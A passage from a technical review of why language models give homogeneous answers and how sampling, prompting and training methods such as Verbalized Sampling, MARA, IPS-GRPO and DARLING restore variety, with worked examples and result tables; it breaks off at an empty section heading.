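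In mathematics, random choices cause errors mainly at particular points. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, describe a shopping problem in which Llama 3.1 8B had to write the price of a pair of football boots. Its most likely token, 20, led to the correct total of 115, while sampling 30 instead led to 105. They found that none of min-p, top-p and similar methods was clearly best. They got better results by training a small classifier to recognise risky points. The model took its most likely token at those points and sampled freely elsewhere. They measured variety by distinct n-grams, so the gain in variety may be more in wording than in methods of solution.

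Jiang and colleagues also tested the sampling method min-p at temperature 2. Extreme repetition became less common, but most of the similarity remained, and they concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues tested no changes to training, and that one sampling method's failure is little evidence about others. They also doubt that min-p increases variety at all. Schaeffer had earlier led a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers, which found no advantage over standard sampling in quality or diversity.

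### Asking for variety

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on fifteen models and twelve topics. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, they told it to think of the obvious metaphor and choose something else. All five increased variety on most embedding measures. The evidence for new ideas was weaker. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the rise in the effective number of ideas, from 3.3 to 4.0, was not statistically significant. The AI model could not classify about 40% of these answers, up from 20%. Some of the unclassified answers may have been original and others merely obscure, and nobody rated their quality.

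Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias, changes the request more radically by asking for several answers in one output, each with a probability. A user can read the whole list, or a program can draw one answer according to the stated probabilities. Suppose a model asked for one metaphor gives the river 85% of the time. Asked for five, it might list the river at 40%, a thief and a sculptor at 20% each, and a weaver and a candle at 10% each. Drawing from that list would use the river less than half as often. The stated probabilities need not match the model's real ones, and the mismatch helps here because matching probabilities would still give the river 85% of the time.

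The method works with any model that follows instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that it makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as usual, and that more capable models benefit more. But the list alone might explain the gain, because a model that lists five answers has the earlier ones in its context as it writes the later ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on two models, using prompts that asked for all possible answers, with and without probabilities. The table gives coverage after 50 answers, as a percentage of what 200 different, perfect answers would score.

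| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "List all", added to the request | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| The same, with probabilities | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| General instruction to give all answers | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| The same, with probabilities (Verbalized Sampling) | 9.1 | 7.3 |

Asking for probabilities made little difference with the general instruction and lowered the score with the simpler prompt. This doesn't contradict the reported gains of Verbalized Sampling over asking for one answer at a time, but it suggests that most of those gains come from asking for a list. The character-name experiment is consistent with this, because it didn't test asking for five sets of names without probabilities.

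Across the 18 open models that Liu and colleagues studied, asking for all answers in one long list instead of one at a time raised the average number of different answers out of 50 from 13.7 to 27.8, but lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7. Answers became shorter, and those near the end of a list were worse than those near the start. Listing works better for titles or names than for finished stories.

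### Lost or hidden

These results bear on the claim by Karouzos and colleagues that changes at inference, when the model is used, cannot by themselves restore the variety that Olmo 3 lost in training. Their evidence was the test without reasoning, which still asked for one answer at a time. When asking for a list doubles the number of different answers, at least some of the missing variety is still in the model.

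Prompting does not recover all the variety lost in tuning, and restoring some of the earlier weights can recover more. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of tuned models with the corresponding layers from before tuning. On open-ended questions with many correct answers, these hybrids gave more varied answers than the ordinary tuned models while remaining accurate. Their answers were still more varied in all three model families when every model received a Verbalized Sampling prompt.

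Whether an answer is "lost" is also a matter of degree. An answer with a probability of 1% will probably turn up in a hundred attempts. One with a probability of one in a million will not, but a different prompt may make it likely. If prompting fails, a little further training may work, as in the experiments by Dierking and colleagues. The claim about Olmo 3 is right if it means that no known prompt or sampling setting restores everything, but too strong if it means that users can do nothing. Even a perfect prompt would not help people who never think to use it, unless a company adds it to its product for them.

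### Why surveys cannot identify the cause

Jiang and colleagues leave open why models give similar answers, and list pretraining data, tuning, memorisation and contamination with other models' outputs as possibilities. A survey of finished models can't distinguish between these causes. Two models may both compare time to a river because human writers do, because raters liked the comparison, or because one model learned from the other's answers, and the similarity score would be the same in each case.

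Comparisons between generations of models have the same weakness. The river metaphor's share was 90.2% in the original data and 80.5% in the newer models, but this is poor evidence that developers have reduced the problem. The original models were open-weight and the newer ones commercial, and the requests were worded slightly differently. Five of the newer models also often offered several metaphors to choose from. On the original measure of how similar a model's answers are to each other, the newer models averaged 0.805, in line with the earlier result.

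The programming study comes closer to isolating a cause, because some of its models are successive stages of one training process. Replacing layers is also more informative than a survey, because it changes the model while keeping the prompt the same. Finding the origin of a particular habit requires access to the training data. Hamilton and Mimno, whose work Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite, traced the recurring story of Elias and the lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. Their result does not show whether later reward training strengthened the habit, and outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models.

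## Training trials that change the target distribution

Training trials can test remedies for low diversity one at a time, whereas surveys of finished models can't show what would have made those models more varied. Several remedies still give each answer its own quality score but replace the usual KL-penalised target distribution. That distribution preserves the reference model's imbalances and, when the penalty weight β is small, magnifies small differences in score.

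### Separating entropy from the reference model

In Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two terms with separate coefficients:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − α Σ π(y) ln π(y) + β Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y).

The α term rewards entropy, and the β term rewards closeness to the reference model. The target distribution becomes

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × e^(r(y)/α),

which is the ordinary KL optimum when α equals β. The method doesn't need reinforcement learning. A version of DPO compares the preferred and rejected answers as usual, but multiplies their log-probability ratio by α under the tuned model and by β under the reference model.

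The table shows answer A's share of the two answers' combined probability when 60% of raters again prefer A to B and β is 0.1.

| α | Reference model gives A and B equally often | Reference model gives B 15 times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary penalty) | 98% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 66% |
| 1 | 60% | 53% |

At α = 1, the target comes close to the raters' own split even when the reference model is lopsided. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same family of targets for a KL penalty combined with an entropy bonus, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. Slocum and colleagues depart from standard practice mostly by using a much larger bonus.

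The ratio α/β in Soft Preference Learning can be compared to a temperature that acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. To test the method, Mistral-7B was tuned on a public set of human comparisons, with ratios from 1 to 11, and sixteen answers were sampled for each of 500 prompts. In all nine plots of three quality measures against three variety measures, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature. In six, it also beat DPO combined with min-p, top-p and similar cutoffs. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 brought in other names but also strings of nonsense, which were much rarer with Soft Preference Learning.

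Quality still fell when the ratio was high. If there are many bad answers, a high ratio can make them likely as a group. The best answer still stays the most likely single answer because, as Slocum and colleagues point out, a whole-answer temperature never changes the order of the answers. Suppose the ordinary target gives one good answer a probability of 90%, while a thousand bad ones share the other 10%. A ratio of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results, which gives the bad answers a total of 91%. Raters also disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in this dataset, and a model that matches their split would reproduce their mistakes as well as their differences in taste.

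In mathematics, the benefit depended on the difficulty of the problem. Slocum and colleagues drew 128 attempts at each of 200 problems from two test sets. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school arithmetic problems, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% at 128 attempts and matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84. We would expect this if extra variety lowers the success rate of each attempt on most problems and raises it on a few. With many attempts, the lower rate matters little on problems that the model would solve anyway.

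### Penalising changes only among correct answers

When rewards are 1 and 0, the KL penalty also penalizes a model both for becoming accurate and for becoming narrow. In the opening example, the penalty was 0.92 for the even model and 3.91 for the single-answer model. Both models had raised the total probability of good metaphors from 40% to 100%, which accounts for ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, of each penalty. The single-answer model's remaining 3.00, which is ln 20, comes from dropping nineteen metaphors.

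*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes a conditional KL penalty that applies only to the second part. It compares how much probability each correct answer has gained with the average gain among correct answers, and penalises the deviations. The even model would incur no penalty, because all twenty metaphors gained equally. In theory, the optimum at any penalty strength is then the reference model with its bad answers removed, so a developer would no longer have to weaken the penalty to get accuracy. On mathematics tests, the conditional version performed better than an ordinary penalty of similar strength.

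This still leaves a good answer rare if it was rare before. Lochab and colleagues also penalise uneven probabilities among the correct answers, so the target makes them all equally likely. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. Pass@64 rose by up to 10 percentage points on AIME 2024, the variety of equations in correct solutions rose by up to 45%, and success on single attempts stayed competitive. Both gains are the largest among many comparisons.

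### Equal probability above a threshold

MARA, the method from GX-Chen and colleagues, extends the idea of an even target to graded rewards. The developer chooses a threshold τ, above which every answer counts as good. In each batch, the algorithm picks as its anchor z the good answer that is most likely under the reference model. It then trains on an adjusted reward:

- r(y), unchanged, if r(y) is below τ;
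- r(z) + β[ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)], if r(y) is at least τ.

Suppose A has a reference probability of 30% and B has 2%, both have a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 15, or about 1.27. In the formula for the target distribution, this increase multiplies B's probability by 15, which offsets its lower reference probability. Every answer above the threshold gets the same target probability, and answers below it keep their ordinary weights.

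In the one-or-two number task from GX-Chen and colleagues, nearly all the ordinary runs gave only one of the two numbers, while many of the runs with MARA gave both. Those MARA runs were as accurate as the ordinary ones. This held with either direction of KL penalty. The task suits MARA well because it has only two good answers and the model could already produce both.

In the chat trial, which was closer to ordinary use, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 real chatbot prompts with a reward model, setting the threshold at an upper percentile of the scores in each batch. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, which measures each answer's reward against the average of the others in its group. They then drew ten answers to each NoveltyBench prompt and counted the different ones. A second reward model, not used in training, scored quality.

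| Model | Quality score | Different answers out of 10 | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward version gave 0.74 more distinct answers than RLOO, about twice the standard error of the difference if the two estimates are independent. The reverse version's gain was smaller than its standard error. Neither version restored the embedding distance that the model had before training. Ordinary training had removed very few distinct answers, so the trial is a weak test of whether MARA prevents collapse. The proof of an even target covers only reverse KL, so the forward version has less theoretical support despite its better result.

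GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on a small model that writes molecules as strings of text. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, similarity to known drugs and ease of synthesis. Within 10,000 reward evaluations in one task, the standard algorithm, REINVENT, found 6,569 different molecules above the lower quality threshold, and MARA found 6,834. Across two tasks, two thresholds and three settings of the algorithm, MARA found more in nine of twelve comparisons, usually by a few percent. But it did not consistently find more kinds of molecule. In the first comparison, REINVENT's molecules formed 67 structurally distinct clusters and MARA's formed 59.

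MARA's target gives equal probability to each acceptable text, not to each mode. If the river metaphor has 900 acceptable wordings and the thief metaphor has 100, the river still gets 90% of the probability. The threshold also removes any reason to prefer an excellent answer to one that barely passes. MARA's bonus grows as an answer becomes less likely under the reference model. At β = 0.1, an answer e^50 times less likely than the anchor gets a bonus of 5, and a long text can easily be that unlikely. So if the reward model wrongly accepts a strange answer, MARA will reinforce it more than a normal one.

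### GFlowNets and FlowRL

Researchers in drug discovery had an alternative to maximising reward before the current interest in language models. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. The name comes from picturing probability as water. A total flow Z enters at the root of the tree of possible texts and divides at every token, and each finished answer should receive an amount equal to its reward R(y). One way to train such a model is to minimise the trajectory balance loss,

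[ln Z + ln π(y) − ln R(y)]²,

which is zero for every answer only if π(y) = R(y)/Z. The model learns Z, which nobody can calculate directly because it is a sum over all possible answers.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted this loss to reasoning models. They describe the result as matching the full reward distribution instead of maximising reward. But they set R(y) to π_ref(y) e^(15r(y)), so the loss is zero when

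π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(15r(y)) / Z.

This is the ordinary KL optimum with β at 1/15, or about 0.067. It keeps two equally good answers in the reference model's ratio, and it isn't proportional to the reward. The training departs from this formula because Zhu and colleagues divide each log-probability by the answer's length, to keep long answers from destabilising training. If all answers have 1,000 tokens, the distribution that brings the loss to zero then has a reward multiplier of 15,000 instead of 15. This doesn't change the ratio between two correct answers with equal rewards, but with graded rewards it would make the target extremely concentrated.

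FlowRL did well in its original paper, which trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and a 7-billion-parameter model on programming. Average scores on six mathematics tests were 10.0% higher than with GRPO and 5.1% higher than with PPO, and the solutions were more varied. The paper did not compare FlowRL with DAPO, which beat FlowRL in the moral-dilemma experiment.

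The learned Z probably isn't the reason for those gains. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used random numbers in place of the network that estimates Z, and average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. This makes sense mathematically, since ln Z pushes all of a model's answers up or down by the same amount when it trains on its own fresh answers, and those pushes cancel on average because probabilities must add up to 1. The network did add noise. FlowRL's gradients were a million or larger in 55 of 421 training steps, while GRPO's never exceeded about 6.

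Liu and colleagues therefore estimate Z by averaging over the group of answers that GRPO already samples. They prove that, without the adjustment for length, the loss has the same target as before, π_ref(y) multiplied by an exponential of the reward. Training was stable for models of up to 235 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2048 on the programming contest site Codeforces, 144 points above FlowRL. These results show that the method works at scale, but accuracy and contest ratings don't measure whether a model uses more ways of solving a problem.

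### Dividing reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues aim to make each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. Their method, IPS-GRPO, changes one step of GRPO. The model writes a group of answers, a program sorts them by outcome, and IPS-GRPO divides each answer's reward by the share of the group with the same outcome. It then calculates advantages as usual.

Suppose a group of ten answers contains outcome A six times, outcome B twice and a wrong answer twice, and correct answers receive a reward of 1. Dividing each reward by its outcome's share of the group gives each A 1/0.6 = 1.67 and each B 1/0.2 = 5. The group's mean reward is 2, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each B has an advantage of +3, each wrong answer has −2, and each A has −0.33, although A is correct. A's probability falls because it is already above one half, its share in the target distribution.

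With exact gradients, an outcome's logit rises at the rate r_i − p_i Σr, where r_i is the outcome's reward, p_i is its probability, and the sum covers all outcomes. Sinha and colleagues prove that the probabilities settle where this rate is zero, at p_i = r_i/Σr. Dividing each reward by p_i removes the feedback loop of ordinary training because it cancels the factor p_i that caused the loop.

The effect appears in a small grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy trained with GRPO ended up going only to the first, while the one trained with IPS-GRPO visited both about equally often. Paths to a destination are like wordings in a mode, so counting outcomes avoids the bias in MARA's target. However, the IPS-GRPO policy still settled on a few of the possible paths to each destination.

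Sinha and colleagues trained the language model Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles, each with a complete list of valid solutions. The model had to propose causal graphs that fit some observations, block structures that fit a view from above, or logical expressions that fit a partial table. The figures are the percentage of valid solutions the trained model found, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical expressions |
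|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These gains are the largest in any of the trials, and they came on tasks where a program can recognise every outcome exactly. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether IPS-GRPO taught the model new solutions or only kept it from losing ones it already had.

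The results on causal graphs also depended heavily on group size and the smallest share that the program will divide by. Raising that minimum from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the figure from 27.5% to 42.0% with groups of eight, but lowered it from 35.3% to 25.6% with groups of 32. The 43.9% in the table is the best result from fifteen combinations of these settings.

In one task, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 molecules above the higher threshold, compared with 418 for REINVENT. This is weaker evidence for dividing by frequency, because the trial replaced REINVENT's entire learning algorithm. If every molecule in a batch is different, they all have the same share, so the division changes nothing.

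### The weakness of proportional sampling

A target proportional to reward works well when bad answers score exactly zero, but badly when many of them score a little above zero. Suppose ten answers score 1 and a thousand score 0.1. Their total rewards are 10 and 100, so the ten excellent answers get 10/110 of the probability, or 9%. Answers sampled from this target have an average reward of 0.18. Most prompts for a story or an essay have far more than a thousand mediocre answers.

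Developers can sharpen the reward first. Cubing it leaves the excellent answers at 1 and lowers the others from 0.1 to 0.001, which raises the excellent answers' share to 91%. With FlowRL's factor of e^(15r) and a reference model that assigns every answer the same probability, the share is above 99.9%. But the exponential also makes an answer that scores 1 about 4.5 times as likely as one that scores 0.9, compared with 1.4 times for cubing. Developers therefore have to choose how much variety among good answers to give up to suppress bad ones.

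Proportional sampling also needs a reward scale with a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every reward leaves a KL-penalised target unchanged, but in this example it would cut the ten answers' share under proportional sampling from 9% to under 2%. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero and can be negative, so a developer would have to transform them before using a proportional target. Letting raters reject every answer would provide a natural zero.

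### When no two outcomes are identical

Dividing by frequency has no effect on images or stories, which practically never repeat exactly. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, a paper from November, replace the count with a measure of crowding. They convert each outcome to an embedding y_i and calculate

ρ_i = Σ_j e^(−‖y_i − y_j‖² / 2h²),

where the sum covers the whole group and h sets how far apart two outcomes can be and still count as neighbours. They then divide each reward by ρ_i. If three of four images are nearly identical and the fourth is far away, each of the three gets about a third of its reward and the fourth keeps all of it. This comes close to the explicit diversity bonuses that other researchers add to rewards, but the purpose here is to reach a target proportional to reward.

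In the first test, an agent moved around a square with four equally high reward peaks. The agent trained with GRPO went to one peak every time. The density-aware version divided its visits almost evenly, with 24% to 26% at each peak, while a GFlowNet's shares ranged from 19% to 32%. GRPO had the highest average reward, at 6.96, because its agent stayed near the top of one peak. The density-aware version averaged 4.59. Sampling exactly in proportion to reward would average about 3.5, so the density-aware agent stayed closer to the peaks than the target distribution requires.

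Shekhawat and colleagues then trained two small language models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion), to rewrite prompts for an image generator. One version of the reward was 1 if the image's automatically scored similarity to the original prompt reached 0.20, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the Vendi score of Qwen3's images for everyday scenes rose from 9.5 under GRPO to 20.1. Similarity fell from 0.26 to 0.22, since the reward was no higher for scores above 0.20. With a second reward that was also higher for closer matches and more attractive images, the Vendi score rose less, from 8.8 to 13.0, and similarity did not fall.

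The Vendi score depends heavily on the width h, ranging from 10.0 to 19.8 across the five widths tested. If h is too small, every image counts as isolated, and if it is too large, all of them count as neighbours. Either way, the rewards keep their original proportions. To use the method for stories, a developer would also need an embedding model that places different plots far apart, even when they share a style.

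### Which entropy to keep

Soft Preference Learning rewards entropy wherever it occurs, including among bad answers. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, another paper from November, offer a way to measure this instead of a new way to train. Their framework, reward-conditioned entropy allocation, divides the total entropy of a model's answers into three parts:

H = H(correct or not) + P(correct) × H(correct answers) + P(wrong) × H(wrong answers).

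They then divide the entropy of correct answers into variety between solution strategies and variety in how the model carries out one strategy.

Suppose a model spreads 40% of its probability evenly over twenty good answers and 60% evenly over a thousand bad ones. Its entropy is 6.02 nats, of which 0.67 comes from the split between good and bad answers, 1.20 from the spread among the good ones and 4.14 from the spread among the bad ones. If training removes all the bad answers and keeps the twenty good ones equally likely, entropy falls by half, to 3.00 nats, even though no good answer is lost.

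Yu and colleagues used the framework to compare six training algorithms, including GRPO and DAPO, on two Qwen2.5 models. An AI judge grouped correct solutions by strategy, and people checked a sample of its decisions. After one pass through 8,000 problems, the models kept between 84% and 99.9% of their effective number of strategies. One algorithm, GTPO, reduced token entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the two models trained with it kept 84% and 86%. Low token entropy is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost most of its strategies.

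Algorithms designed to protect entropy had mixed results. KL-Cov kept 92% of strategies in the larger model, compared with 90% for GRPO. Clip-Cov kept 94% up to step 3,600, but by step 4,000 the larger model's accuracy on a standard test had fallen from 61% to 0.2%, and it never recovered. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, so the small differences between algorithms may be due to chance.

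### How far the trials go

| Method | Target distribution | Needs a rule for "the same outcome"? | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Learning | π_ref^(β/α) × e^(r/α) | No | 7 billion parameters |
| MARA | Equal for every text above the threshold | No, so modes with more wordings get more | 3 billion |
| FlowRL and GFlowRL | Same form as the ordinary KL optimum | No | 32 billion and 235 billion |
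| IPS-GRPO | Proportional to reward, by outcome | Yes, an exact one | 4 billion |
| Density-aware scaling | Proportional to reward, by region of embedding space | Yes, a distance and a width | 0.6 billion |
| Reward-conditioned entropy | None, since it only measures | Yes, for solution strategies | 7 billion |

The methods whose targets are most even across modes need the most information about what counts as a different answer. That information is much easier to get for puzzles than for stories, and IPS-GRPO's large gains come from puzzles.

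In most of these trials, the inventors of a method chose the tasks, the settings and the competing algorithms. Where other teams have tested these methods, the results are less favourable. FlowRL beat GRPO in its inventors' tests but found fewer solutions than GRPO in two of the three puzzles used by Sinha and colleagues. They were promoting a rival method, so their comparison isn't neutral either. An independent team could provide stronger evidence by training the same model with each method for the same number of steps, tuning the settings equally, and having people judge the quality and modes of the answers.

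The effect of model size is also uncertain. A larger model may start with more good answers, leaving more for an even target to preserve, or its reference probabilities may be more uneven. Only the FlowRL family has results above 7 billion parameters, and its target corrects an uneven reference model the least.

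## Training trials that reward variety

IPS-GRPO and related methods are designed to reach a chosen target distribution. Other methods, which have no such target, measure how much an answer differs from other answers to the same prompt and use the result to select, weight or reward answers during training. How useful the extra variety is depends on how a method measures difference and how it combines that measure with quality.

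### Choosing which answers to compare

Developers who run DPO on a model's own answers often sample several and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO objective but choose a different pair. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
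2. A threshold ρ splits off two sets. With ρ at 25%, the good set contains every answer in the top quarter of the range of scores, and the bad set contains every answer in the bottom quarter.
3. The algorithm picks the most unusual good answer and the most ordinary bad one.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the former to the latter.

Suppose a model writes these six metaphors for time. A high number in the third column means the model was unlikely to write that metaphor.

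| Answer | Score | −ln(probability) | Set at ρ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Time is a river that carries us all. | 0.90 | 9 | Good |
| B. Time is a river with no bridge back. | 0.85 | 12 | Good |
| C. Time is a tailor who only takes in. | 0.75 | 19 | Good, preferred |
| D. Time is a thief. | 0.50 | 6 | Neither |
| E. Time is a river, as rivers are. | 0.20 | 11 | Bad, rejected |
| F. Time is soup on a Tuesday elbow. | 0.10 | 24 | Bad |

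Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer A to F. DivPO trains it to prefer C to E, which makes the tailor more likely and a dull use of the river less likely. But because F is so strange, DivPO doesn't penalize it, and so does little to keep unusual nonsense rare.

Besides probability, Lanchantin and colleagues tried word frequency and an AI judge as measures of unusualness. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The paper reports the number of different values as a share of correctly formatted answers. The last column shows that share converted back into a count.

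| Training | Different values, as a share of valid answers | Valid answers | Different values per attribute in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% | About 1,100 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | About 2,000 |
| DPO, sampling new answers during training | 8.5% | 100.0% | About 850 |
| DivPO, sampling new answers during training | 54.1% | 99.8% | About 5,400 |

By the published share, ordinary DPO reduced variety, but it nearly doubled the number of different values because far more answers were valid. DivPO's gain is large by either measure. (The format check accepts any text as a name or city, so invented ones count too.)

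The abstract also reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO. That figure comes from lists of five story keywords, and quality fell by 6.4%. When the original Llama model expanded the keywords into one-paragraph stories, DivPO's stories had only 15% more distinct words than DPO's.

### Giving unusual winners more weight

DivPO uses only two answers from each pool. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) use all the preference pairs in a dataset and multiply each pair's DPO loss by the winner's deviation, its average distance from the other answers to the same prompt. They rescale the deviations so that the lowest is zero and the average is one. Four answers with deviations of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 could get weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3.

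If optimisation were ideal, these weights would have a very large effect. Suppose readers are evenly split between two stories, but the more unusual one has twice the weight. The weighted loss is lowest when the model predicts odds of 2 to 1 that a reader will prefer the unusual story, instead of even odds. At β = 0.1, the value Chung and colleagues used, the target distribution raises those odds to the tenth power, so the unusual story becomes 1,024 times as likely relative to the other as it was in the reference model. The weights also stay fixed during training, even as the unusual story becomes common. In theory, the method could therefore replace one dominant mode with another.

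Chung and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on stories from a Reddit forum where many people answer the same prompt and readers vote on the results. A weighted version of DPO produced more varied stories than ordinary DPO, in meaning or in style depending on which the embedding model measured. The best Llama model's stories were nearly as varied in meaning as the human ones, and a reward model trained to predict votes scored them only slightly below GPT-4o's. A similar weighting also worked for ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model.

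Quality fell when there were at most four stories per prompt, probably because many winners had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but somewhat reduced variety. When Chung and colleagues used DivPO to train a model on the same forum data, its stories were less varied than those produced with their own method.

### Multiplying quality by distinctness

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes variety part of the reward. Its method, DARLING, uses a classifier trained on human labels to group answers that mean the same thing. An answer's distinctness is the share of the other answers that fall outside its group. DARLING multiplies this share by the answer's quality score and trains the model with a version of GRPO.

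Among the six metaphors, A, B and E all use the river, so each differs from three of the other five and has a distinctness of 0.6. The other three have a distinctness of 1. The table compares multiplying quality by distinctness with adding them, where the sum gives distinctness three times the weight of quality. Each advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's mean, because DARLING leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

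| Answer | Quality | Distinctness | Advantage if multiplied | Advantage if added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. River | 0.90 | 0.6 | +0.12 | −0.25 |
| B. River | 0.85 | 0.6 | +0.09 | −0.30 |
| C. Tailor | 0.75 | 1 | +0.33 | +0.80 |
| D. Thief | 0.50 | 1 | +0.08 | +0.55 |
| E. Dull river | 0.20 | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.95 |
| F. Nonsense | 0.10 | 1 | −0.32 | +0.15 |

Adding quality and distinctness reinforces the nonsense and suppresses the best answer. Multiplying them prevents this because an answer's reward can never exceed its quality score. The quality scale must start at zero, since multiplying a negative score by distinctness would penalise unusual bad answers more than common ones.

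Unlike a fixed weight, DARLING's bonus for a mode shrinks as that mode becomes more common. Without a KL penalty, two modes with qualities of 1 and 0.8 have equal rewards when the better one has 56% of the probability. Ordinary reward maximisation would give the better mode all the probability.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chatbot prompts. GPT-4o judged the models' answers on AlpacaEval, a general test of helpfulness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged their answers on the creative-writing part of EQ-Bench.

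| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing rating (Elo) | Different answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| With GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| With DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| With DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, original | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| With GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| With DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Removing the division by the standard deviation accounts for much of the improvement. GRPO without it reached 52.6% on AlpacaEval, more than half of the way from standard GRPO to DARLING. DARLING with the division produced only 3.35 different answers. The diversity column is also a favorable test for DARLING, because its classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's scoring classifier.

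The choice between multiplying and adding mattered less here than in the six-answer example. When Li and colleagues put both scores on the same scale before adding them, the 8B model reached 53.2% and 5.23 different answers. Adding the scores can therefore work, but only with the right weights.

The mathematics results were scored without a diversity classifier. On four sets of competition problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 23.4% on a single attempt when trained with GRPO and 26.9% with DARLING. Its pass@128 was 53.4% with GRPO and 61.0% with DARLING. For the 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING's advantage was 1.9 points on a single attempt and 10.2 points on pass@128.

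### Scoring a whole set

DARLING gives each answer its own reward. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) instead score a set of attempts and give every attempt in the set the same learning signal. The score is the set's average reward times the share of attempts that are distinct, or zero if all of them are alike. No per-answer score can reproduce this set-level reward.

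Four successes by the same route score 0. Three successes by one route and a failure by another score 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so training may reinforce all four attempts, including the failure. Hamid and colleagues intend this, because an unusual failure may lead to a new way of succeeding. For single-step tasks with rewards of 1 and 0, they prove that once one successful action is common enough, the objective discourages sets that contain only that action.

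The objective is harmful when a task has only one good answer. Suppose a model gives that answer with probability p and a single wrong answer otherwise. If it samples four answers independently, the expected score is (p − p⁴)/2, which is highest when p is 63%. A model trained perfectly on this objective would therefore be wrong more than a third of the time. DARLING avoids this because a wrong answer with a quality score of zero gets no reward, however unusual it is.

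Hamid and colleagues tested small neural networks, not chat models. In BabyAI, an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball" through a grid of rooms, and two attempts count as distinct if they visit different rooms. In the hardest of the four BabyAI tasks, the new method succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for PPO and 20.6% before reinforcement learning. In the simplest, it succeeded 80.2% of the time, compared with 73.0% for REINFORCE (an older algorithm) and 46.2% for PPO. Knowing several routes apparently helped when the researchers moved the starting point in the simplest task to a different room, where the usual route no longer applied. The new method then succeeded on the first attempt 60.6% of the time, compared with 41.3% for REINFORCE.

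Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to language models in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. They base the diversity score on a determinant calculated from the similarities between answers in a group. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for unrelated ones.

### Giving each mode a label

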